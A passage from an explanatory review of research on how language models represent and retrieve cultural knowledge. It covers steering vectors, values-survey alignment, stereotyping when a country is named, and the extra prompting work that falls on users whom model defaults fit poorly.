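The researchers then built a vector for each country by strengthening the features that were more active for it than for the other countries. They used these vectors to steer the model's creative writing and had two AI judges compare the results with what the model wrote when the prompt named the country. For the larger Gemma model, the judges found the steered text more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%, and called the rest ties.

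Each country had 25 comparisons:

| Country | Steering alone: wins, losses | Steering and naming the country: wins, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 5, 11 | 13, 5 |
| Israel | 5, 10 | 9, 6 |
| Russia | 10, 10 | 11, 8 |

Steering alone won 19 comparisons and lost 3 for Thailand, and won 15 and lost 5 for India. Without steering or a named country, the writing had scored very low on these cultures. Khanuja and colleagues conclude that the model had relevant knowledge it didn't use by default.

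That is plausible, but the two AI judges in the experiment scored how Thai a story seemed, not whether its details were correct. Strengthening an olive-oil feature will put olive oil into a story, and a judge may then find the story more Greek. This requires the model to have some concept of olive oil, but not to know much else about Greece. The researchers also chose the steering strength for each country by searching for one that scored higher with the judges than naming the country did, which biases the comparison in favour of steering.

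The results for Egypt show why a poor result on such a test can't establish that knowledge is absent. Steering alone did worse than naming the country, but combining the two did better than naming the country alone. The researchers suspect that the vector contained relevant information but didn't identify Egypt clearly enough.

### Cultures that models represent weakly

*CulTrace* (Yu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason to think that some knowledge is thin. The researchers trained one language model to describe another's internal state in words, layer by layer. When Llama 3.1 8B worked on a question about snacks in South Korean shopping malls, the descriptions of its middle layers mentioned snacks in Japan. Korea appeared at layer 18, and hotteok, the filled pancake the model answered with, appeared at layer 22.

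The researchers applied this method to three small models and ten cultures. The table shows how early, on average, the right culture first appeared in Llama, and how often the descriptions named it across all layers of each model:

| Culture | First layer, Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Ministral 8B (%) | Gemma 3 4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 12.8 | 50.6 | 36.0 | 62.2 |
| United States | 13.2 | 37.7 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
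| Spain | 13.9 | 53.1 | 38.8 | 46.1 |
| Ethiopia | 17.9 | 44.4 | 32.2 | 34.4 |
| Azerbaijan | 18.4 | 21.8 | 9.5 | 12.1 |
| Algeria | 21.9 | 6.9 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

For questions about Algeria, the descriptions of Llama's internal state often mentioned Japan, North Africa, France or Morocco instead. Japan was the most common wrong culture in Llama for every country asked about, while in Gemma the wrong culture was usually the United States.

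The questions already named the country, so the problem with Algeria is different from the localization gap, and a user can't fix it by naming the country.

But the percentages don't measure how many facts a model knows. The United States scored low in two of the three models, even though both surely have plenty of information about American life. Yu and colleagues relate this to the tendency to treat America as the unstated default. The describing model may also favor some country names over others. Slow recognition of Algeria suggests weaker associations, which would make facts harder to retrieve, but it doesn't show that the facts are missing.

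An earlier version of this work, CultureScope, came closer to claiming that knowledge was missing. As Chelombitko and colleagues summarise it, the models knew less about less-documented cultures and so were less prone to entangle them with dominant ones. The current version reports more confusion for less-documented cultures. These findings may be compatible, since the two versions used different methods and a model could well confuse Algeria with its neighbours while having few Algerian facts to mix up with French ones.

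### The language of the question as a cue

A model may also know a fact but retrieve it more easily in one language than another. In the mythology study, Greek names came out 24 percentage points more often in English than in modern Greek. Chinese and Finnish names came out 7 and 6 points more often in their own languages, but these two gaps may be noise, because they are only slightly larger than the 4-point difference between two sets of English wordings for Mesopotamian names.

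*The Masked Advantage* provides much larger evidence, from June 2026. As the previous section explained, it compares questions about local life with general questions in order to separate access to local knowledge from skill in the language. The two kinds of question may differ in difficulty, so the researchers used a standard model from educational testing:

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*)))

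Here *b* is the difficulty of the question, which they assumed to be the same in both languages, and *θ* is the model's ability on that type of question in that language. A difference in *θ* can be turned into a more familiar number. Take a question that a model answers correctly half the time in English. Its average chance of answering correctly in the local language would be:

| Languages | General question (%) | Local question (%) |
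|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | 23 | 43 |
| Bengali, Greek | 28 | 44 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | 32 | 48 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | 37 | 55 |

Models do much worse on general questions in Telugu or Nepali than in English, but the drop is much smaller on local questions. After correction for language skill, the local language had an advantage on local questions in 98% of model-language combinations. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which have stronger language skills, usually did better on local questions in the local language even without the correction.

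Translation may account for part of this. The local questions were originally in the local language and were translated into English, while the general questions were translated from English into the other languages. If translation makes questions a little harder to understand, it would hurt performance in English on the local questions and in the other languages on the general ones, and both effects would enlarge the apparent advantage. Native speakers removed poor translations, which should have limited the problem.

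The researchers attribute weaker answers in a local language often to limited skill in that language rather than to missing cultural knowledge. This explanation is reasonable for facts the model can give in one of the two languages. But the measure compares languages with each other, so a model that knew very few facts about Nepal could still show a large advantage for Nepali. The questions were also multiple choice and named the country, which left the model less to retrieve on its own.

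Five models, each with extra training in one language, all did better on local questions in that language than in English. Compared with general-purpose models, their corrected advantage was larger for Greek and Polish but slightly smaller for Persian and Arabic. For Persian and Arabic, the extra training seems to have improved the models' language skills without adding much access to local knowledge.

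### How the findings fit together

All of these results are better explained if a model's knowledge depends on the strength of the cue. They conflict only if a model must either have a piece of knowledge or lack it. A model may give one fact whenever the prompt names the country, and another only in some wordings or in the local language. It may only recognise a third in a list, and it may never have learned a fourth. Chelombitko and colleagues accept that confusion inside the representation and failure at the output can occur in the same model.

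The studies also sampled different parts of this range. Much of the steering benchmark consists of easy questions, such as whether Istanbul or Chicago is in Turkey, so nearly all its failures are failures to use known facts. The mythology questions require names that may be rare in the training text, so more real gaps in knowledge are likely there. CulTrace measures how clearly a model represents a country, which probably affects how strong a cue the model needs.

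For a single fact, a tester can estimate where a model stands by giving it more and more help. Suppose the fact is the Finnish god of war:

1. Ask for the name in English in ten different wordings.
2. Ask again in Finnish.
3. Offer ten names from Finnish mythology, of which only one is the god of war.

If "Turisas" appears in three of the ten English answers, the model probably has the name stored but retrieves it unreliably, and better elicitation should help. If it appears only in the Finnish answers, the model needs the Finnish language as a cue to retrieve it. A model that does no better than chance on several such lists probably lacks the knowledge, although another prompt might still bring it out.

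The difference also affects how to interpret an elicitation gap. A model with few facts about Algeria would score badly whether or not the prompt named the country. Its elicitation gap for Algeria would be small, perhaps smaller than for Japan, even though the model served Algerian users worse than Japanese users.

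## What naming a culture in the prompt fixes, and what it costs

Naming the country improves the answers to many factual questions, provided the model has learned the facts. But people also use cultural prompting for values, manners and taste, where a country has no single right answer. Success there can mean stating a fact correctly, such as which drink is most common in Turkey; predicting an average, such as how important Turks say religion is in their lives; or serving one person, such as a Turkish user who wants help with a wedding speech and may or may not be religious. A model can do well at one of these and badly at another. Most research on cultural prompting has tested only the prediction of averages.

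### Values surveys and the cultural map

The term "cultural prompting" comes from Tao, Viberg and colleagues' *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023; final version in *PNAS Nexus*, 2024). They asked five OpenAI models ten questions from large international values surveys, such as whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, a bad thing or neither.

Social scientists use these ten questions to place countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and concern for the environment. The other runs from traditional to secular values. To find a country's position, researchers turn each answer into a number, put the ten numbers on a common scale and combine them into two weighted sums, *x* and *y*. The weights come from a statistical analysis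 of which answers tend to go together. A model's answers go through the same calculation, and its distance from a country *c* is:

*d*(*m*, *c*) = √[(*x*ₘ − *x*_c)² + (*y*ₘ − *y*_c)²]

Tao and colleagues told each model to answer first as "an average human being", and then as an average human being born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. All the prompts were in English. The researchers averaged the results over ten wordings for every model except GPT-3.

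| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries that came closer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0 |

Naming the country sometimes reduced the distance greatly. GPT-4o's default answers were furthest from Jordan, at 4.10, and naming Jordan cut the distance to 0.36. But the average distance with the country named was still 1.57, about as far as GPT-4o's default answers are from Uruguay.

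For some countries the prompt made matters worse. These were the five largest losses for GPT-4o:

| Country or territory | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Andorra | 0.21 | 2.26 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |

GPT-4o's default answers were closer to Finland's than to any other country's, yet the model got Finland badly wrong when told to answer as a Finn. The resemblance evidently didn't come from accurate knowledge of Finland. A good default score can therefore be a coincidence, and a model may know more about a country than a bad score suggests.

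Many different sets of ten answers also lead to the same point on the map, so a model can land close to Jordan while getting several individual answers wrong. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* argued that some of the apparent Western bias may come from this short questionnaire rather than from the models.

### Newer models, including Chinese ones

*The American Ghost in the Machine*, from December 2025, used a different questionnaire, which scores countries on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions, including individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. Eight models each filled it in 50 times for each prompt, and the researchers added up the differences between the model's six scores and the country's. Naming the country in the system prompt reduced this total for seven of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.1's total, for instance, fell from 1,037 points to 792.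 The exception, Llama 3.1, moved away from the named country in five cases out of six.

The results by country were more mixed:

| Country named | Change in total distance, all eight models (%) |
|---|---|
| India | −22.3 |
| Japan | −19.1 |
| China | −17.2 |
| United States | −13.2 |
| Iran | +3.5 |
| France | +13.6 |

Every model that answered as France ended up closer to the United States than to France. GPT-5 was 159 points from France and 75 from the United States. The models came closer to Japan and China but still had difficulty with both, and none closely matched China. Japan scores very high on Hofstede's masculinity dimension, which roughly measures how much a society prizes competition. The models scored low on it, and naming Japan in the prompt didn't change that.

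The same two researchers compared naming a country with writing in its language. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, tested six models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, a Chinese company. These were the models' combined distances from China:

| Prompt | Total distance from China |
|---|---|
| English, no country named | 1,350 |
| Chinese, no country named | 1,145 |
| Chinese, China named | 1,059 |
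| English, China named | 948 |

Naming China in English worked better than writing in Chinese, even when the Chinese prompt also named China. But both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States than to China under every prompt, and GPT-5 never came within the 20 points per dimension that the researchers counted as a loose match. The older GPT-4.1 came closest, 89 points away in total, when asked in Chinese with no country named.

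These distances are rough because Hofstede's method adds a constant to each dimension, and the researchers chose constants that centred their own results. A badly chosen constant would shift all the models' results in the same direction, so the agreement among all eight models' results for France is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Prompts written by software

These studies used short, hand-written prompts, so a better prompt might do more. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (March 2026), Eren, Cook and colleagues searched for one automatically. They used the same ten questions and map as Tao and colleagues, but tested five open-weight models. Their hand-written prompt was "You are a citizen of", followed by the country.

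For the automatic version, a second language model proposed many possible instructions. The software tried each one on a group of countries and kept the one that brought the answers closest to the survey results. The researchers then measured the distance for other countries, which the search had not used. The table gives the most successful version of the search:

| Model | No country named | Hand-written prompt | Optimised prompt |
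|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The optimised prompt cut the remaining distance by 59% for Llama 4 and by 19 to 25% for Gemma and the two GPT-OSS models. The one-line prompt was better for Llama 3.3. The search also depended on a capable model to propose the instructions. When a 1-billion-parameter model proposed them, Gemma 3 did worse than with the hand-written prompt.

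Countries far from the default gained most. For GPT-OSS 120B, Jordan came 4.29 points closer and the United States only 0.14, although these two figures include countries that the search had used. Eren and colleagues report that optimisation can improve the average but still fail for some countries.

Part of the gain may come from a general shift in answers rather than from the model's knowledge of each country. The search used the same ten questions as the final test and used real survey results to choose between instructions. All five models start near the self-expression end of the map, away from most countries. An instruction that simply pushed answers towards survival values would bring the models closer to many countries that weren't used in the search.

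A more detailed prompt can also supply the answers. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tested three small open-weight models on Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. They turned survey questions into practical choices. For example, a question about the importance of religion became a choice about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. A profile of the country worked better than its name alone, especially for Vietnam and India, and the researchers suggest that the profile made existing knowledge more accessible. But they had written the profile from the country's average survey answers. The models may have needed only to apply the information in the profile, so the improvement is weak evidence of existing knowledge.

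Dang and colleagues also found that moving a model along one axis of the map moves it along the other. Pushing it towards more secular values, for example, also shifts its position between survival and self-expression. People's answers are correlated in a similar way, so the models may have learned something real about how values go together. But this correlation makes it hard to correct one value without changing others.

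### Predicting a population or adapting to a user

The wording of a cultural prompt determines which job the model tries to do. Telling a model that the user is Jordanian, telling it to answer as a Jordanian and asking it to predict a Jordanian's answer are different requests. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared them on 101 survey questions in 13 combinations of language and country. They measured how far each prompt moved the answers towards those of real respondents, starting from the model's answer in English with no country named. Distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative figure means that the answers moved away:

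| Model | Local language only | User's country stated | Answer as a national | Predict a national's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which it did no better than role-play. The gains were mainly on questions about religion, gender roles and work. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult. Gemini's figures are less certain than the others because it gave no usable answer to about a fifth of the prediction questions.

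Even after the best gains, much of the remaining distance from the human answers may reflect disagreement among people rather than error by the model. GPT-5.4's distance fell only from 0.343 to 0.270 when it was asked for a prediction, but the measure compares a single answer from the model with the whole spread of answers from a country. If 62% of people say yes and 38% say no, the best single answer is "yes", which still scores a distance of 0.38.

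The small effect of stating the user's country isn't necessarily a fault either. A Jordanian who asks whether divorce can be justified may want an independent view rather than a guess at what most Jordanians think. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on how far a model should adapt to the user's country, and a survey of national opinion can't settle that question.

### Everyday manners in 90 societies

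Values surveys measure broad attitudes, but users often want to know how to behave. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, September 2026) compares four models' estimates with a survey in which more than 25,000 people rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as talking, flirting or reading a newspaper, were in each of ten situations. The researchers named a society and asked each model to estimate the average rating there. The models were again predicting averages, but for specific behaviours.

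The study measured two kinds of accuracy. The ratio *k*, which is the spread of the model's estimates divided by the spread of the real ratings, shows how accurately the model estimates the size of the differences between societies. The correlation *r* between the estimates and the real ratings is high if the model correctly distinguishes stricter societies from more relaxed ones. If the real ratings in three societies are −1, 0 and 1, a model that estimates −0.4, 0 and 0.4 has a perfect correlation but a ratio of 0.4.

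These two figures allow a rough estimate of how much the models gained from knowing the society. Leaving aside errors in the overall level of the ratings, the squared error, relative to that of a model that gives every society the same rating, is:

relative error = 1 + *k*² − 2*kr*

| Model | Ratio *k* | Correlation *r* | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
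| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.91 |

All four models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. The low correlations are a more serious problem. With average correlations this low, the models' estimates were hardly more accurate than estimates that ignored the society, and scaling up the estimated differences to their real size would have made the errors larger.

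The models distinguished societies fairly well on norms about kissing and flirting, but poorly on norms about talking and reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. People write little about where it is rude to read a newspaper, so the models may have had little to learn from.

Writing the prompt in the local language helped modestly. In a test of 16 societies and 30 scenarios, it raised correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and restored 22% to 69% of the missing variation, depending on the model. In a further test with four societies, the added variation matched the real differences better in two models but not in the other two. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model recovered the difference between them in English or Arabic.

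When the prompt named no society, each model's estimates were close to those it gave for the United States, but not especially close to what Americans had actually said.

One limit of the survey is that about 70% of respondents were students, although asking GPT-5 specifically about students made almost no difference. GPT-5.4 and Claude ran without reasoning, and reasoning might have improved their estimates. Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out.

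### More uniform and more stereotyped stories

Naming a country can also change answers to prompts that have nothing to do with that country. Veselovsky and colleagues gave five models 24 writing prompts in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, with and without a sentence naming the user's country. Some prompts called for local detail, such as a recipe for a local dish, while others were unrelated to place, such as explaining photosynthesis to a five-year-old. Each model answered each prompt 30 times.

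The researchers then measured how similar the 30 answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. Naming the country made the answers more alike, raising the score from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.298 to 0.323 for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o's score rose only from 0.317 to 0.324, which could be chance. Some increase is unavoidable, since 30 stories set in Turkey have more in common than 30 stories that could be set anywhere.

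GPT-4o also compared pairs of answers and judged which was more stereotyped and which was more faithful to the culture. The table shows the resulting scores for Gemma 2 9B, including a version in which the researchers added a steering vector instead of naming the country:

| Language | Stereotyped: no country | Country named | Steered | Faithful: no country | Country named | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
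| Bengali | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Russian | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| French | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| English | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Turkish | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Naming the country in the prompt raised the scores for both local content and stereotyping in every language. Stereotyping rose most for the United States, so this drawback doesn't affect only non-Western users.

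Steered answers were nearly as varied as those with no country named. They were less stereotyped in every language except French and more faithful in every language except Turkish, but most of these differences are within the margin of error. The reduction in stereotyping is clear only for English, and the gain in faithfulness only for Bengali.

Steering could also produce an answer from the wrong culture. When the researchers asked in English for a traditional dance, the vector for Bangladesh produced Bharatanatyam, which is from Tamil Nadu in India. The vector for Turkey produced dabke, which the model itself described as a dance of Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. A model was the judge throughout, and nobody from the cultures concerned assessed the stories.

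### A label for a group, and the people in it

One explanation for the stereotypes is who writes the training text. People seldom name their own group when they write about daily life, but outsiders writing about the group have to name it. A prompt that names the group may therefore bring out the outsiders' view. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested this idea with 3,200 participants and four models from 2023, including GPT-4, in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025).

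They told the models to speak as members of 16 American groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. They compared the answers with what members of each group wrote about themselves and with what outsiders wrote when imitating them. When asked what life is like for the group, models speaking as a person with impaired vision gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own writing in 18 of 24 comparisons. For models speaking as a White person, this was true in 23 of 24. Asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 dwelt on being unable to see the crowds at the border. The effect was less consistent for other groups, and it didn't appear when the models judged whether a message was offensive.

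The models also made each group too uniform. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 typically covered only three. Raising the temperature added variety, but on most measures the answers were still less varied than the human ones when the text stopped making sense. Replacing "Black man" or "Black woman" with a typical name usually brought the answers closer to what group members wrote. Names seem to be a less dependable cue for countries. *Prompt and Prejudice* (Rajesh, 2026) tested eight models on eight countries and found that names influenced the answers less reliably than stating the country explicitly.

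Wang and colleagues studied old models and groups within one country, so their figures don't apply to national cultures. But they looked at what individuals say, whereas the values surveys and the study of manners score only a country's average or overall spread of answers. This difference matters because a model could match Jordan's average exactly and still give every Jordanian the same advice.

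Even with the best available prompt, a model may still lack facts about less-documented places, and it poorly captures how everyday manners differ between societies. A better prompt might reduce both problems, but a prompt that names only a country does not identify which of its people is asking. If 62% of them would give one answer, a model that correctly predicts the majority answer is still wrong for the other 38%.

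## Who does the extra prompting work, and whether it falls unfairly on non-Western users

Naming the country in a prompt improves many factual answers, but the user has to think of doing it. The *prompting burden* is the extra work a user must do to get an answer as good as another user gets by default: noticing that the prompt needs more context, wording it, disclosing details such as their country, and checking the answer. Critics argue that this burden falls unfairly on non-Western users. Their argument combines claims about models, users and fairness, some of which have much better evidence than others.

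### Five steps to one answer

Suppose someone in Nairobi asks a chatbot in English when tax returns are due, and it answers 15 April, the American deadline. In Kenya, the deadline for individuals is 30 June. An American who asked the same question would be finished. The Kenyan still has to:

1. notice that the answer assumes another country;
2. know which cue would help, since "in Kenya" will probably work and "please be accurate" probably won't;
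3. word the cue, perhaps in a second language;
4. disclose something personal, which matters little for a country but more for a religion or an illness;
5. check the new answer, which may also be wrong.

Noticing that an answer is meant for another country is probably the hardest step, because people mostly ask about things they don't know. A Kenyan would recognize a price in dollars as foreign, but nothing about a tax deadline shows which country it comes from, so someone filing a return for the first time may believe the wrong date.

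The burden is hard to see because a user who believes a wrong answer doesn't complain or ask again, so the conversation looks like a success. Benchmarks also hide it, because researchers who begin a question with "I live in Turkey" have already realised that the country matters and put it into words, and they check the response against an answer key. The score measures how well the model does after someone has done this work, but not how many users would do it.

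A simple formula separates the parts of the cost. Let *p* be the share of a person's questions for which the default answer assumes the wrong place, and *q* the share of those errors that the person notices. Let *c* be the cost of correcting an answer, and *h* the average harm from believing a wrong one. Then:

Average cost per question = *p* [*qc* + (1 − *q*)*h*]

Suppose the default is wrong for 10 of every 100 questions, a correction takes half a minute, and a wrong answer that the user believes wastes 30 minutes. These numbers are invented, as is the assumption that naming the country always works and takes five seconds:

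| User | Minutes spent on cues | Minutes lost to unnoticed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices 8 of the 10 errors | 4 | 60 | 64 |
| Notices 2 of the 10 errors | 1 | 240 | 241 |
| Names the country in every question | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Users who notice few errors do the least extra prompting but lose the most time, so a company that measured burden by counting follow-up messages would wrongly conclude that theirs was the smallest. Naming the country in every prompt takes little effort, but only users who already know about the problem are likely to do it.

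### Sen's bicycle

In the 1980s, the economist Amartya Sen argued against judging how well off people are by the goods they own. His example was a bicycle, which a person with a disability may be unable to ride. Two people can therefore own identical bicycles but differ greatly in their ability to get around, and Sen thought this ability was what mattered. The circumstances that determine how much a person can get out of a good are called conversion factors. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns later added that a bicycle is also less useful where there are no paved roads or where custom forbids women to ride alone.

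Having access to a chatbot, like owning a bicycle, does not guarantee that a person can make good use of it. Two people may have the same model and subscription, but one may have more prompting skill or speak a language that the model handles better. These differences are conversion factors, which affect how much a person can do with a resource. The fit between the model's defaults and the user's surroundings is another. Unlike a disability or a bad road, which can limit a cyclist, a poor fit comes partly from the product's design, as it would if a bicycle came in only one frame size.

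Some conversion factors are more basic than prompting. For the 20 community health workers in rural India who took part in *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), the cost of a connection may matter more than the wording of a prompt. The workers tried a chatbot that played the part of a caller, and network problems disrupted four of the conversations. One worker said they didn't have enough money to pass on information and use WhatsApp. Another liked speaking to the chatbot because she often found small text on a phone hard to read.

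### The argument

The case for unfairness has five premises:

1. Default answers fit some users better than others.
2. Users whom the defaults fit badly need extra steps to get equally good answers.
3. Those steps cost something.
4. Developers could avoid imposing that cost.
5. Imposing an avoidable cost on these users is unfair.

The conclusion critics usually draw holds only if the badly served users are mainly non-Western, which is the weakest part of the claim about fit. Models do fall back on American facts, prices and customs, but GPT-4o had its largest localization gap for the United States, and models can overlook Australians and New Zealanders who ask questions in English. The evidence supports the more modest claim that defaults fit some users better than others, and that people in less-documented countries are often among those they fit worst.

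### Do some users really need extra steps?

One objection is that every user has to supply context. An American with a tax question may have to name a state, and anyone with a medical question may have to give an age, because no model can infer these details.

This is true, but the argument is about the difference between users. An American and a Kenyan who both have to state their income do the same work, but if only the Kenyan has to add the country, that is an extra step. A proper comparison would give both people the same kind of question and measure how much each must do to get an equally good answer.

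An experiment with writing suggestions comes fairly close to measuring the extra prompting work. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a public figure, one about a festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half saw suggestions from GPT-4o appear in the text box as they typed. They could accept, edit or ignore the suggestions but had no access to the prompt behind them, so any extra work was editing and typing.

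| Measure | Indian writers | American writers |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per text, no suggestions | 278 | 232 |
| Seconds per text, with suggestions | 180 | 161 |
| Suggestions accepted (%) | 25 | 19 |
| Final text that came from suggestions (%) | 53 | 42 |
| Texts with at least one edited suggestion (%) | 63.5 | 59.4 |

The suggestions saved Indian writers 99 seconds per text and American writers 71, a difference that could be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues still conclude that the Americans benefited more, because each accepted suggestion sped up Indian writers less.

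That measure is misleading because it divides a writer's whole speed, not the gain in speed, by the number of accepted suggestions. The Indian participants wrote more slowly even without suggestions, so they would score lower even if each suggestion helped them just as much. The difference in editing is also weak evidence, at about 4 points with a margin of error of roughly 12. The researchers reported it as highly significant, but they ran the test on 100 random resamples of each group's texts, which makes a small difference look far more certain than it is.

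The experiment therefore doesn't show that Indian writers lost time, but it provides better evidence that the suggestions changed what they wrote. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. When Indian participants wrote about a public figure, the first name it suggested was never the person they ended up choosing.

A program could tell from a text whether an Indian or an American had written it 90.6% of the time when the writers had no suggestions, and 83.5% of the time when they did. For the emails, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%, although the emails gave writers little reason to mention Indian food or festivals. The suggestions also moved Indian writing towards the Americans' unaided style more than they moved American writing towards the Indians', though both effects were small. In the paper's examples, a writer without suggestions described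 worshipping the goddess Lakshmi at Diwali, while one with suggestions wrote about family gatherings, gifts and happiness.

Whether this is a loss depends on the text. An Indian employee writing to an American manager might welcome the change, but someone describing a family festival might not. In either case, measuring users' time or effort would not reveal the change, because accepting an unsuitable suggestion is quicker than correcting it.

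### Is one short sentence enough?

Typing "I live in Kenya" takes a few seconds, and some chatbots can remember it for later conversations. In tests by Veselovsky and colleagues, one such sentence removed much of the gap for the larger models. If that is the whole burden, it seems too small to be a serious injustice.

The sentence is easy to type, but people may not think of it. In *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to get information from ChatGPT about subjects such as vaccines, immigration and highway repairs. The researchers looked for eight prompting strategies, including giving context, asking for sources and asking for step-by-step reasoning. Of the 747 people whose conversations they could analyse, 24% used at least one. (The paper gives 19.1%, because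 it divides by all 937 participants.) Only 10% gave the model context, and some of these were probably repeating the scenario in their instructions.

More educated participants used more strategies, but the study didn't measure whether these strategies made the answers more accurate. People who ask plain questions may get good answers too. All the participants were in the United States, so the study can't show whether Kenyans are more or less likely to give context.

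Skill seems to affect how much people gain. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (May 2026) had 179 students at Texas A&M University spend three days teaching themselves how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the rest could use anything except language models. The ChatGPT group scored 56% on the final test and the others 48%.

Students who were good at writing prompts and at filtering and applying the answers benefited more from ChatGPT. The benefit didn't depend significantly on a student's grades or earlier knowledge of the subject. Among beginners using ChatGPT, those given a list of topics and an order to study them in scored 45%, against 38% for those without one, though this difference was only weakly significant. An extra hour of study a day made no difference, so knowing what to ask may matter more than having extra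 time.

The main weakness is the measure of skill, which Anand and Idan describe in one place as self-assessed by students and in another as inferred from students' behaviour. More people also left the group without ChatGPT (20 against 9), which could have affected the comparison.

Experience may also help. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) compared people who had joined Anthropic's chatbot Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, as judged by Claude itself. The difference was about 3 points for similar tasks and 4 after further adjustments for factors such as country, language and choice of model. These users may have learned to prompt better, but people who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude and so left the comparison.

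If practice does improve results, people in countries that adopt chatbots later will be at a disadvantage because they started late, but that disadvantage should shrink as they gain experience.

### Imperfect English and second languages

Among people who write English well, non-native speakers get answers almost as accurate as native speakers do, even though weaker English can make the cue harder to word. *Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert et al., 2024) collected more than 12,000 prompts from 124 native and non-native speakers and tested them on five models. On classification tasks with a definite right answer, GPT-4o scored 94% with native speakers' prompts and 93% with non-native speakers' prompts. The difference was no larger for the other four models.

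On the one subjective task, inferring the rating that went with a food review, all five models did better with text from non-native speakers. GPT-4o scored 84% on their reviews and 77% on those by native speakers, which the models often interpreted as more positive than the writers intended. In the published version of the paper, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2025) report that whether the user was a native speaker had little effect on longer writing tasks.

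These results provide little evidence about people with poor English. Every participant's English was at least at the level of a high-school or university graduate, and the researchers discarded prompts from people who had misunderstood the task.

Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026) simulated less proficient users in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* They used software to add spelling mistakes, simplified phrases or casual wording to four translation prompts, then tested six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on three language pairs. Of the realistic errors, spelling mistakes did the most damage. Simplified phrases did little damage, and one prompt even worked better with them.

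The choice among the four original instructions mattered more than nearly all of the realistic errors. Many of the lower scores also came from unwanted text around the translation, which a person could ignore, rather than from a worse translation. So a user with imperfect English may lose less from the mistakes than from choosing a poor prompt. But choosing well is difficult because the best instruction for one model was sometimes the worst for another. The study covered only translation and the rating of translations, and software rather than real learners produced the errors in its prompts.

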